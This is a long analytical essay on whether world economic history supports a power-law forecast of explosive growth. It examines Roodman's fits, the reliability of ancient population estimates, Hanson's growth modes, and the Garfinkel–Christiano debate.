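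The data probably account for much of the difference. Kremer's series starts in 1 million BCE and ends in 1990, whereas Roodman's population series starts in 10,000 BCE and ends in 2019. In the fits to output, leaving out the oldest figures lowers B by 0.08 or 0.09, and adding the years from 2000 to 2019 lowers it by 0.04. The same changes could affect the population fits more, because population growth has slowed more than output growth. Kremer's estimates also changed a lot when he altered the weights or the last year. A fair comparison of the methods would apply both to the same population series.

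### What the published margins cover

The standard errors in the table cover only sampling error, the uncertainty about the median date that remains if the equation is correct. The margin of 5.5 years in the 1960 paper also covers only sampling error, but it is based on the assumption that the variation came from independent errors around a fixed curve.

The margins of error on these dates don't include the uncertainty from choosing between variants. The dates from Roodman's four main fits to output span 32 years, and switching to yearly figures moves the preferred date by more than three times its standard error. Sampling error can't be the main explanation, because the fits describe the same history and share most of their pre-1950 observations. The dates differ because the model describes some parts of that history poorly, so adding or removing those parts changes the result.

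Johansen and Sornette's margin of ten years covers a little of this variation, because it comes from changing the first and last years of their series. But they kept the same formula throughout, so their margin is also too narrow. The spread of Roodman's variants isn't a proper margin either, because he picked four plausible combinations of data, and other reasonable choices could give dates outside their range. Changing the historical figures themselves, for example, also moves the date.

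Error in the form of the model is harder to measure, and none of the published margins covers it. Starting from 2019 output, Roodman's four fits put the chance of avoiding an infinite economy between 10^−154 and 10^−43. All four results are practically zero, but they don't independently confirm one another because the fits use the same equation. Testing that equation would require comparing it with models in which growth can level off, or can accelerate without an end date, as in Lee's, and not just with more variants of itself.

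Even a small change to the equation can remove the end date. Bellina and colleagues point out that a model that moves forward in separate steps never becomes infinite in finite time, because each step adds a finite amount. Suppose that a quantity initially grows by 1 percent a year and that its growth rate is proportional to its size. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after 100 years. Now suppose that it grows once a decade instead, by 10 percent at first and by a proportionally higher percentage as it gets larger. After 100 years it is only 6.1 times its original size. After 150 years it is about 16,000 times its original size and still accelerating, but it is still finite.

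Real growth has such delays, since children take years to grow up and factories take time to build. The delays make little difference while growth is slow, so the smooth model and the one with steps fit the historical record almost equally well. Near the end date the two models diverge completely, so Bellina and colleagues warn against using the fitted parameters of their smooth model for long-term prediction. Roodman makes a similar point about his own equation, which assumes that new output and new ideas affect growth instantly. He thinks this assumption may be accurate enough when growth is 1 percent a year, but perhaps not when it is 1 percent an hour.

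## How far does the date depend on uncertain historical figures?

Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for world output in 10,000 BCE is a rough estimate of population multiplied by a rough estimate of output per person. The same is true of nearly all his figures before 1500. Errors in these figures affect the fitted exponent B, and therefore the end date.

### Building a series back to 10,000 BCE

Output at each date is population multiplied by income per person. For population from 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, Roodman uses the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. From 1500 he uses Angus Maddison's estimates, and for the last few years he uses United Nations estimates.

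The fits that start in 1 million BCE need three earlier population figures, which Roodman takes from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres of land, or about one million people. Hanson (2000) called Deevey's figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones. Roodman checked one of these, an estimate of half a million people sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, and found that the density and area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. He kept Deevey's figures because nobody had clearly improved on them.

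For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman uses Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence, $400 a year. Maddison also gives world average incomes for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. From 1000 to 1500, for example, population rose from 265 million to 438 million and income from $453 to $625. By 1300 the logarithm of population had completed 61 percent of its rise, so he assumes the logarithm of income had too, which gives an income of $551. This rule supplies the income figures for 18 of the 21 dates before 1500 in his preferred series.

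The rule can go wrong, as Roodman shows with the Black Death. World population fell from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, so income in his series also falls, from $551 to $541. But historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague, when fewer people shared the same land. Roodman's separate series for France, which draws on wages and prices in sources such as records of work on Chartres Cathedral, rises by 26 percent over the same century.

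The rule also gives an odd result for the first millennium. Maddison's average income falls slightly between 1 and 1000 CE, from $467 to $453, while population grows. To connect the two income figures, the rule has to lower income as population grows, though it does the opposite for the next 500 years.

Maddison's benchmarks are rough too. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, his estimate for Roman Italy makes the average Roman somewhat richer than today's average Malawian and somewhat poorer than the average Madagascan. Roman Italy left no national accounts to support such a precise ranking.

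Uncertainty about early income matters less than uncertainty about early population, because almost all the early growth in output comes from population growth. Between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE, income per person rises by only 56 percent in Roodman's series, while population grows 110-fold. The early part of the fit is therefore only as good as the population figures.

### Why agreement between sources is weak evidence

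Many authors have published long population series, and Roodman notes that their world totals rarely differ by more than 30 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because, as he adds, the estimates aren't independent, since authors copied, adjusted or extended earlier ones.

For most of the period after 10,000 BCE, Kremer took his figures from McEvedy and Jones, and De Long took his from Kremer. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background document for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison used McEvedy and Jones to fill gaps in his data and drew heavily on them for all dates before 1500. De Long warned that the close agreement between estimates did not make them correct. He also found one large exception to this agreement, an estimate for 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others.

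Another exception is more important because the evidence for its date, 1 CE, is relatively good. Roodman's series has 168 million people in that year, while the United Nations series that Johansen and Sornette used starts with about 300 million, nearly 80 percent more.

Newer compilations have mostly not replaced these sources. Roodman's income figures include the Maddison Project's revisions for Western Europe, which help raise the world average for 1500 from Maddison's $566 to $625. But he notes that the project did not estimate new world totals, so he still relied on Maddison's 2010 database. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still lists that database among its sources, along with the Maddison Project's 2023 release.

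The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which maps past population and land use, has changed more often. Roodman used the version described in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017). Its compilers have since released version 3.3 (*History Database of the Global Environment 3.3*, 2024), version 3.4 (*HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2024)*, 2025) and version 3.5 (*HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*, 2025). All three are described as including updated population estimates, but it is unclear whether the early world totals have changed. A revision to those totals would not directly change Roodman's fit, because he took only the error ranges from HYDE. He left out its population figures because he thinks they mainly interpolate between older estimates and so would add observations without adding information.

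### Guinnane's criticism

The most detailed criticism of McEvedy and Jones is *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, in which Guinnane (2021), an economic historian at Yale, argues that their figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy, a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, was open about this. He and Jones wrote that they had no basis for calculating the population of north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they printed figures for it anyway.

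Guinnane inferred from their book how McEvedy and Jones filled such gaps. They often seem to have chosen a round growth rate and calculated the population from it. They also gave the same growth to countries they thought were similar. In their figures, population grows by the same percentage between 1 and 1000 CE in 35 percent of countries, and Afghanistan has exactly half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. In other cases, they judged what kind of economy a country had and how many people it could support. A researcher who uses these population figures to measure economic growth is partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones believed about the economy.

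The population estimate for 1 CE is the most worrying example for fits to the world total. McEvedy and Jones defended their low figure by saying that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Guinnane cites two demographers who call this a dangerous circularity. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, makes the same complaint and concludes that the evidence can't support a history of world population before 1900. Serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

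No one seems to have replied directly to Guinnane. McEvedy and Jones had defended their figures in advance, in a passage Roodman quotes: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." They could point to evidence such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome. Economists who use the book have mostly argued that nothing better covers the whole world.

Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, whereas Roodman needs only the world total. Errors for single countries would partly cancel in that total if they were independent. But if authors apply the same growth rate to many countries, a mistake in that rate shifts all their figures in the same direction.

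The circularity favours a smooth record, but not clearly a power law, since McEvedy and Jones had exponential growth in mind. If they left out slumps because they expected a rising curve, any smooth curve will fit their figures better than it fits what happened, and Roodman's model will underestimate how large the shocks were.

### Turning error ranges into weights

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put the uncertainty of HYDE's population figures at ±1 percent for 2000 and later, ±5 percent for 1900, ±25 percent for 1700, ±75 percent for 1 CE and ±100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Roodman reports that they did not say how likely the true figure is to lie within these ranges. He applies the ranges to output, although they cover only errors in population.

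If h is the range as a fraction, each observation gets the weight

weight = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

The 2 is there because each step in the fit compares two figures, and both contain errors. The 1 represents random historical shocks. When measurement error is large compared with the shocks, the recorded change is less informative about growth, so it should get less weight in the fit.

Roodman calls this theory rough, and it probably gives the old figures too much weight. He uses output itself as a stand-in for the size of the shocks, but the shocks in his preferred fit are much smaller. Over the century after 600 CE they are typically about 16 percent of output, while the HYDE range for 600 is ±57 percent. If the errors in the figures for 600 and 700 were independent, the same reasoning would give the step from 600 to 700 a weight of about 0.04, compared with 0.6 from Roodman's formula. The errors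 are surely not independent, because a source whose figure for 600 is too high will usually have too high a figure for 700 as well, so the right weight lies somewhere between the two.

### Moving all the old figures up or down

Roodman also used the ranges to test how much the date depends on the old data. He refitted his preferred series twice, once with every figure multiplied by e^(−h) and once with every figure multiplied by e^h. He multiplied because subtracting 100 percent from the population in 10,000 BCE would have reduced it to zero. The table shows the effect on four of the figures.

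| Year | HYDE range | Weight | Output in the series ($ billion) | Scaled down | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 4.3 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 | 78.4 | 37 | 166 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 | 397 | 309 | 510 |
| 2019 | ±1% | 1.00 | 73,640 | 72,907 | 74,380 |

With the lower figures, B falls from 0.552 to 0.492 and the median end date moves from 2047 to 2050. With the higher figures, B rises to 0.616 and the date moves to 2043.

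These are small changes for such large revisions. Lowering the old figures makes early economies smaller and their growth slightly faster, which weakens the link between size and growth and so reduces B. But the test hardly changes the recent figures, which largely determine the fitted curve's current growth rate. By the rule in the opening section, that rate is 1 divided by the product of B and the years left. The three fits have 31, 28 and 24 years left in 2019, and multiplying each by its B gives 15.3, 15.5 and 14.8. The growth rate in 2019 is therefore almost the same in all three, between 6.5 and 6.8 percent. Revising the old figures moves the date only by changing B, which here changes by only slightly more than its standard error.

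For 1 CE, at least, the downward revision goes further than the evidence allows. Output of $37 billion, at Maddison's income of $467 per person, implies a world population of 79 million. The Random Lives blog post *How many people have ever lived?* points out that a Chinese census of 2 CE recorded nearly 60 million people and that estimates for the Roman Empire are generally around 45 to 60 million, so the two empires together had at least 100 million. A consistent error across all the old figures therefore matters little for the predicted date, much less than the 26-year difference between using yearly and ten-yearly figures after 1950.

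### Switching to De Long's series

In his other test, Roodman replaces his series with the one in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). The two series have nearly the same population figures up to 1400 but very different income figures.

De Long inferred early incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when the world was richer, and each extra percentage point of yearly growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long took this as a sign of Malthus's mechanism and assumed that the same relation held before 1820. Before he adjusts them for new goods, his early figures follow the formula

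income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in percent a year

The growth rate in this formula is an average over three neighbouring intervals. For 1400, these run from 1340 to 1600 and average 0.117 percent a year, which gives an income of $476. For 1300, the average is slightly below zero and income is $331. De Long's estimate of income per person therefore rises by 44 percent over the century of the Black Death, while Roodman's falls. The rise matches what historians believe about Europe, but its size depends heavily on population growth after 1500, which can't have affected incomes in 1400.

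De Long then adjusted for new goods, because conventional figures value past production at recent prices and take no account of goods that didn't exist yet. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods unavailable in 1800, so the range of goods has grown about fourfold. He therefore multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. He also published a series without this adjustment, and another that held income constant before 1500.

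Roodman rejects both steps. De Long estimated the link between income and population growth from a period when the world was escaping Malthus's trap, and it may not hold for the millennia inside the trap. He also relied partly on interpolated figures, and his three-interval averages ignore the length of each interval, so a gap of 13 years counts as much as one of 200. His method also did not predict Maddison's later estimates well. Maddison has income falling from $467 to $453 between 1 and 1000 CE and then rising to $566 by 1500, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494 and then only to $512. On new goods, Roodman points out that quality and variety also improved between 800 and 1800. He can't measure those gains, so he makes no adjustment for any period.

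When De Long reprinted the paper as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), he wrote that it was time to update it because his thinking on many of the issues had changed.

De Long's figures end in 2000, so Roodman ended his own series there too in order to compare the two. Switching to De Long's figures lowers B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moves the median end date from 2031 to 2022. The date is earlier, even though a lower B would normally make it later, because the curve fitted to De Long's figures is growing faster in 2000, at about 8.8 percent a year by the same rule, compared with 5.4 percent for Roodman's.

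Different ancient income figures probably did not cause that difference, since large changes to the old figures hardly affected the curve's final growth rate in the scaling test. The fourfold adjustment in De Long's preferred series is a more likely cause, because it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth when spread over two centuries. If Roodman used that series, the nine-year shift partly reflects how modern goods are valued, so it does not isolate the effect of ancient incomes.

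### Errors that come and go

The scaling test moves all the old figures in the same direction, by an amount that changes smoothly over time, so every boom and slump stays roughly where it was. But the actual estimates could be too high at one date and too low at the next, and correcting them would change the timing and speed of growth in the record.

The population estimate for 1 CE could determine whether output grew or fell over the next thousand years. In Roodman's series, output grows by 53 percent, from $78 billion to $120 billion. If 300 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, with the same income per person, output started at $140 billion and fell by about 14 percent. Replacing his series with De Long's doesn't test this possibility, because De Long's population for 1 CE is almost the same.

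Historians have found errors of this kind where they have better records. McEvedy and Jones estimate that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26 percent a year from 1650 to 1700. Guinnane compares this with a reconstruction from records of births and deaths, in which the population shrank by 0.07 percent a year. Dates in prehistory can be wrong by much more. Popular Science's *Humans started transforming Earth a lot earlier than we thought* reports on a survey in which farming in 27 regions began more than 1,000 years earlier than HYDE had estimated. Demographers often estimate early populations from the number of people a type of farming could feed, so a mistake about when farming began can also lead them to misdate population growth.

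Scattered errors would tend to make B too low, just as short booms do in the yearly fits, because if the estimate for one date is too high, growth after that date will seem too slow. A B that is too low would make the predicted date too late. Smoothing by the compilers, by contrast, hides real slumps and makes the standard errors too small.

A fuller test would refit the model to many versions of the record, using other researchers' population estimates and errors that differ from date to date. The scaling test gives a rough idea of how far the date could move. If the product of B and the years left stays near 15.5, the end date is about 2058 for a B of 0.4 and about 2041 for a B of 0.7. So if one power law describes the whole period, poor ancient data alone are unlikely to move the date by more than a decade or so. They matter much more for the question of whether growth was already accelerating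 steadily before the Industrial Revolution, which Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to settle.

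## Does history show steady acceleration or a few separate jumps?

All the fits to output so far use one curve for the whole record. But the rise from very slow to fast growth could also have come in steps. In that case, each long era, such as the farming era, was a growth mode, a period of exponential growth at a roughly constant rate, and the rate jumped much higher at a few transitions. If so, the size of the economy doesn't determine its growth rate in any regular way, and the formula that produces an end date doesn't apply.

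### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned this idea into a model of world output over two million years. He used De Long's estimates back to 10,000 BCE and newer population estimates for earlier dates. In the simplest version, output is a sum of exponentials, each with its own doubling time d:

Y = a₁ · 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/d₂) + …

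A term with a short doubling time starts out tiny and makes no visible difference for a long time. Eventually it becomes larger than all the others, and the whole economy then grows at about its rate. The table shows the fit in Hanson's May 2000 draft.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
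| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson had no natural interpretation for the term with a doubling time of 58 years. The fit seems to need it only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. In a second version he therefore combined each pair of terms x and y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary sum. The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is close to zero. Three modes are then enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, and the fitted a for the change between them is 2.4. For the change to industry it is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

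Hanson prefers the second version, but growth since 2000 hasn't matched it. In that version, the new mode overtakes the old one in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year by then, on the way to 11 percent. Actual growth in 2019 was 2.9 percent. De Long's adjustment for new goods, which Hanson's figures include, would add less than one percentage point.

Both versions have an average error below 2 percent on Hanson's measure, while the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004, has an error of 10 percent. This comparison favours the modes unfairly, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two. A better test uses only the data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicts that output will grow 35-fold by 2000, compared with 37-fold in De Long's figures. That is impressive, although Hanson chose four terms after seeing that three fitted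 the full record visibly worse. The second version predicts only a 22-fold increase.

### When the next mode might come

Hanson forecast another jump by assuming it would resemble an earlier one. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the three modes before it, the sum of exponentials puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on the mode. He also treated the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as an even earlier mode, which gives 2162. The new doubling time would be between about 18 days and four years.

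The second version gives a much narrower range of doubling times, from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Its three dates are less helpful. Two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson wrote, and the third is 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Hanson is suitably cautious in the final paper's abstract, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days.

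A sum of exponentials is finite at every date, so Hanson's fitted model has no end date, but an endless series of such jumps would have one. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, which is roughly the pattern in his second version. A mode with a doubling time of 6.3 years lasts about 50 years, the next lasts four months, and the one after that lasts less than a day. The total is about 51 years, so infinitely many modes fit into a finite time, as the shrinking doubling times of a power law do. If we draw a line through Hanson's steps, the growth rate rises with size roughly as a power law with B = 0.9.

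Hanson thinks that even one more growth mode would probably bring the economy to fundamental physical limits within a few decades, so he does not expect an endless series of them.

### A smooth trend to 2150

In the same month of 1998, Hanson published two forecasts whose predicted dates differed by about a century. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement, used growth modes to suggest a transition within about 50 years, while *Is a singularity just around the corner?* put very fast growth about a century and a half ahead.

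The essay is about investment. People want a higher return on their savings if they expect to be richer later, so the return has to be p + g, where g is the growth of consumption per person and p, about 3 percent a year, is the rate at which people discount the future. If population grows at rate n, Hanson's equations give

savings fraction = (g + n) / (g + p)

Strictly, the fraction is savings relative to the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. It was 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. A straight line through these values reaches 100 percent around 2150. As long as n is below p, the fraction can reach 100 percent only if g becomes infinite. The date therefore comes from extending a straight line to a limit, as in the power-law fits.

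The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that only three data points supported the line, not counting a very crude one for 1750. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic and did not expect finer data to follow it. At 2019 growth rates, the fraction is about 60 percent, lower than in 1995.

The essay's economic argument has held up better than its predicted date. For growth to become very fast, technology has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still invests in. That requires improving almost every kind of capital, because whatever improves slowly becomes a bottleneck. For example, the price of computers was falling very quickly, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and their uses was not. Hanson therefore doubted that a single invention could speed up the whole economy quickly, though many inventions together might do it slowly.

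### What the pre-industrial record can show

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* compares continuous acceleration with a single change of pace around the Industrial Revolution. Everyone in the debate agrees that growth sped up around that time. Garfinkel asks whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, a question that requires data from before the change.

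A fit to the whole record can't distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, because one lasting rise in the growth rate is enough to make B positive. Garfinkel gives the example of a population that doesn't grow at all until 1700 and then grows by 2 percent a year. A regression on this population gives a B clearly above zero, although size has no effect on growth.

A single jump between two periods of constant growth would give about the same B as Roodman's estimate for output. In his figures, growth averaged about 0.075 percent a year from 5000 BCE to 1500 and has averaged about 3 percent since 1900. Halfway through each period's doublings, output was about $24 billion in the first and $12 trillion in the second. Growth was 40 times as fast in an economy about 500 times as large, and a power law through those two points has B = 0.6, close to Roodman's preferred estimate of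 0.55.

Garfinkel repeated his growth-rate regression on population since 10,000 BCE, adding one observation at a time. The exponent was not significantly above zero until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. When he gave long intervals more weight, it was above zero for most of the period. But this was mainly due to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which covers the early spread of farming. Without that interval, the exponent was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

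The same interval accounts for most of the early acceleration in Roodman's series. Output grew by about 0.005 percent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, 0.073 percent from then to 1 CE, and 0.083 percent from 1 CE to 1500. With Roodman's preferred B, growth should have been more than four times as fast in the last period as in the middle one. If 300 million people were alive in 1 CE, as in the United Nations series, growth slowed by almost half between those two periods. These figures look more like one jump and a long plateau than steady acceleration, but they are too uncertain to support either reading firmly. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

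Garfinkel also looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers can count the human remains and charcoal that radiocarbon dating assigns to each period, and use the counts as a rough guide to population. In many regions the counts show a burst of growth followed by flat or falling numbers. The researchers often attribute the growth to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the data can't help decide between steady acceleration and a few separate jumps.

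His other reasons come from economic history. Most of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came from Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people, is usually thought to have made very little technical progress in the same period. South Korea's economy has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's, and the difference in their populations can't explain that. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much they could produce. These are good reasons to think that much besides size affects growth. They are weaker evidence against the idea that average growth rises with size over thousands of years, because individual countries can differ greatly from the average.

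### The exchange under the post

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He argued that a series of exponentials has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that it fits poorly after 1500, where the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries instead of switching from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answered that he wouldn't expect a transition to look like a sum of two exponentials, and that crops from the Americas had caused an unusual rise in population at the start of this one. His reply is reasonable, but the theory of separate jumps is hard to refute if a jump can take 400 years and have any shape.

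Christiano also objected to Garfinkel's list of differences between farming and industrial economies, which included energy, transport, education, finance and attitudes to commerce. He argued that if many separate things affect growth, growth should change smoothly unless something makes them all change together. Garfinkel replied that historians think these things did change within a few centuries, and that some of the changes probably caused others. In one account, by the historian Robert Allen, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and growth then sustained itself.

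Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. Garfinkel accepted Roodman's objection that the question is whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1. He had started by testing B = 1 and had only partly rewritten the document, which he granted could mislead readers. He then said he would count a result as agreeing with the acceleration reading if perfect data from 5000 BCE to 1700 gave an estimated exponent not significantly below 0.5. That standard is fair, and 0.5 is close to Roodman's own estimate for the whole record.

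Roodman also objected to how people treat errors in this debate. No data can refute the claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to size, because any departure from the curve can be treated as noise. A testable model has to specify what the noise looks like. If the curve is wrong, the data will usually stay on one side of it for long periods, and a statistical test can detect this. But Roodman's own preferred fit fails such a test, so the objection applies to continuous acceleration as well.

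He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past, but he complained that nobody had a simple theory of them. Taken literally, a sum of exponentials means that the seeds of every later economic revolution already existed 12,000 years ago and were growing at their own fixed rates. It describes growth as a function of the date, while a theory should explain how each state of the economy leads to the next.

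Roodman also argued that jumps would not make an explosion much less likely, because Hanson's next growth mode could soon lead to yet another mode. Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought the two past jumps in growth should alone put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent, though below what a power law implies.

Roodman and Garfinkel ended their exchange disagreeing about what drives growth. Roodman pointed out that economists count institutions and culture as "technology", and that these might also improve faster when more people and more societies try things out. Garfinkel doubted that institutions develop by accumulating ideas, though he and Roodman disagreed less about the forecast than about the history.

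### How unexpected was the Industrial Revolution?

When Roodman fitted his model only to the years from 10,000 BCE to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it actually was in 1820, according to his comment on Garfinkel's post. Output in 1820 looks ordinary when the model is fitted to the whole record, but that fit includes data from the Industrial Revolution.

A one-in-ten result is weak evidence by itself, since 35 steps should produce three or four by chance. The runs of high results in the first century of industrialisation and low results since 1960 are stronger evidence, and Roodman concluded that, within his model, he could not dismiss them as noise.

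Constant growth within the farming era doesn't predict the Industrial Revolution either. At Hanson's doubling time of 860 years, output would have grown by 10 percent between 1700 and 1820, but it actually grew by 87 percent. Hanson's full model fits the record because it adds faster growth modes, and someone in 1700 would have had very little data to estimate them from.

### Nielsen's separate curves

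Ron Nielsen combines parts of both readings. He argues that growth is hyperbolic, with B = 1, but that the record consists of several hyperbolas with breaks between them. In *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015), he finds three hyperbolas for population. The end dates below follow from his constants, and each growth rate is 1 divided by the years left until the end date.

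| Period | End date of the curve | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | about 103 CE | 0.010% | 0.17% |
| 500–1200 CE | 2013 | 0.066% | 0.12% |
| 1400–1950 CE | 2037 | 0.16% | 1.1% |

Nielsen connects the break after 1200 with five disasters, including the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. He finds no break at the Industrial Revolution, because 1 divided by population follows the same straight line from 1400 to 1950. He concludes that the take-off that economists try to explain never happened.

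Nielsen's end dates of 1979 for output and 2045 for population come from a different pair of curves, in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*. These curves describe Maddison's figures from 1 CE to about 1950, when both series began to grow more slowly than the curves. The output curve partly supports his claim about the Industrial Revolution, because it gives growth of 75 percent between 1700 and 1820, close to the 87 percent in Roodman's series. But Nielsen, too, already had the later data when he fitted the curve.

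Nielsen calls the population data since 1 CE exceptionally good because different estimates mostly agree to within 10 percent. But the compilers borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Nielsen takes it to be.

Even if his curves are right, they give reason to distrust end dates. Someone who fitted the first curve in 500 BCE would have expected an infinite population about 600 years later. Instead, the growth rate had fallen by more than half by 500 CE. The second curve gave a date of 2013, but it stopped fitting the population eight centuries earlier. Each date assumes no further break, and the curve gives no information about when one might come.

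### Telling the two readings apart

Better figures for the farming era would help most to settle the question. Roodman's preferred value of B implies that the growth rate rose about fifteenfold between 5000 BCE and 1500, while a single farming mode implies that it stayed the same. This difference is so large that population estimates wouldn't have to be very precise to distinguish the two, but they would have to be independent of one another and of any theory about growth.

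A fairer statistical comparison would also be useful. Roodman rejected constant growth over the whole record, but we would expect that result whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. Hanson compared his modes with a hyperbola but made no allowance for the modes' extra parameters. A better test would include random shocks in both models, fit them to the same data, and score how well each predicts later observations from earlier ones.

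Future growth could provide a clearer answer. In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that within a century or so the economy will move to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster, and that the transition will take less than five years. Under a power law, the growth rate would instead rise over decades.

A new mode should also exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy before it affects the total. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, which matches the growth rate of his industrial mode. World output in 1750 took around a century to double. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out under Garfinkel's post that a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. The start of a transition can therefore be invisible in world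 totals. But most fast-growing sectors slow down before they change the whole economy, so finding one is only weak evidence that a new mode is coming.

### What independent jumps would mean for the date

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Roodman's projection in a series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers what would change if the acceleration reading were wrong. He thinks the past data fit that reading reasonably well, though ambiguously. If better data ruled it out, he would replace Roodman's extrapolation with something like Hanson's, which also allows for explosive growth this century or somewhat later. The theoretical argument that automated research could speed up growth would remain, but with less support from history.

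Karnofsky also wants to answer people who say that predictions of a radical change need extraordinary evidence because growth has always been constant. Either steady acceleration or a few separate jumps is enough to answer them, because both include large increases in growth. But he grants that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern in timing or speed.

Without such a pattern, a predicted date has very little support. If the jumps are independent events, we can't predict when the next one will come from the economy's size and growth rate. We can only estimate how often jumps happen.

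The chance of another jump depends on whether we count by years or by doublings of output. There have been two jumps since 10,000 BCE, to farming and to industry. If jumps are equally likely in every year, the chance of another in the next century is about 2 percent. Output has doubled between 15 and 16 times over the same period. If jumps are equally likely in every doubling, and the economy keeps growing by 3 percent a year, the chance is about 43 percent. Christiano favours counting by doublings, which seems more sensible if growth itself creates the opportunities for change. A jump in the 2040s is no more likely than one in the decade before or after under either method.

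The two readings differ less if larger economies are more likely to jump. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may need an economy of some minimum size, or that the number of chances to discover one may grow with the economy. The record would then be a power law with large, irregular steps, and an end date could serve as a very rough guide. But two jumps are too few to show that size caused them.

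## What remains of the prediction after slower growth since 1960?

Under a power law, the level of output determines how fast the economy should grow next, so we can check Roodman's preferred fit decade by decade. The second column below comes from Roodman's output series. To get the third, we put output at the start of each period into his fitted equation.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve at the start |
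|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% |

The economy grew much faster than the curve after the Second World War but has grown more slowly than it since the 1980s, so output falls lower in its predicted range with each observation from 1960 onward.

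Output was almost nine times as large in 2019 as in 1960. With B = 0.55, that increase should have more than tripled the growth rate. Instead, average growth fell from 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.6 percent in the 2010s.

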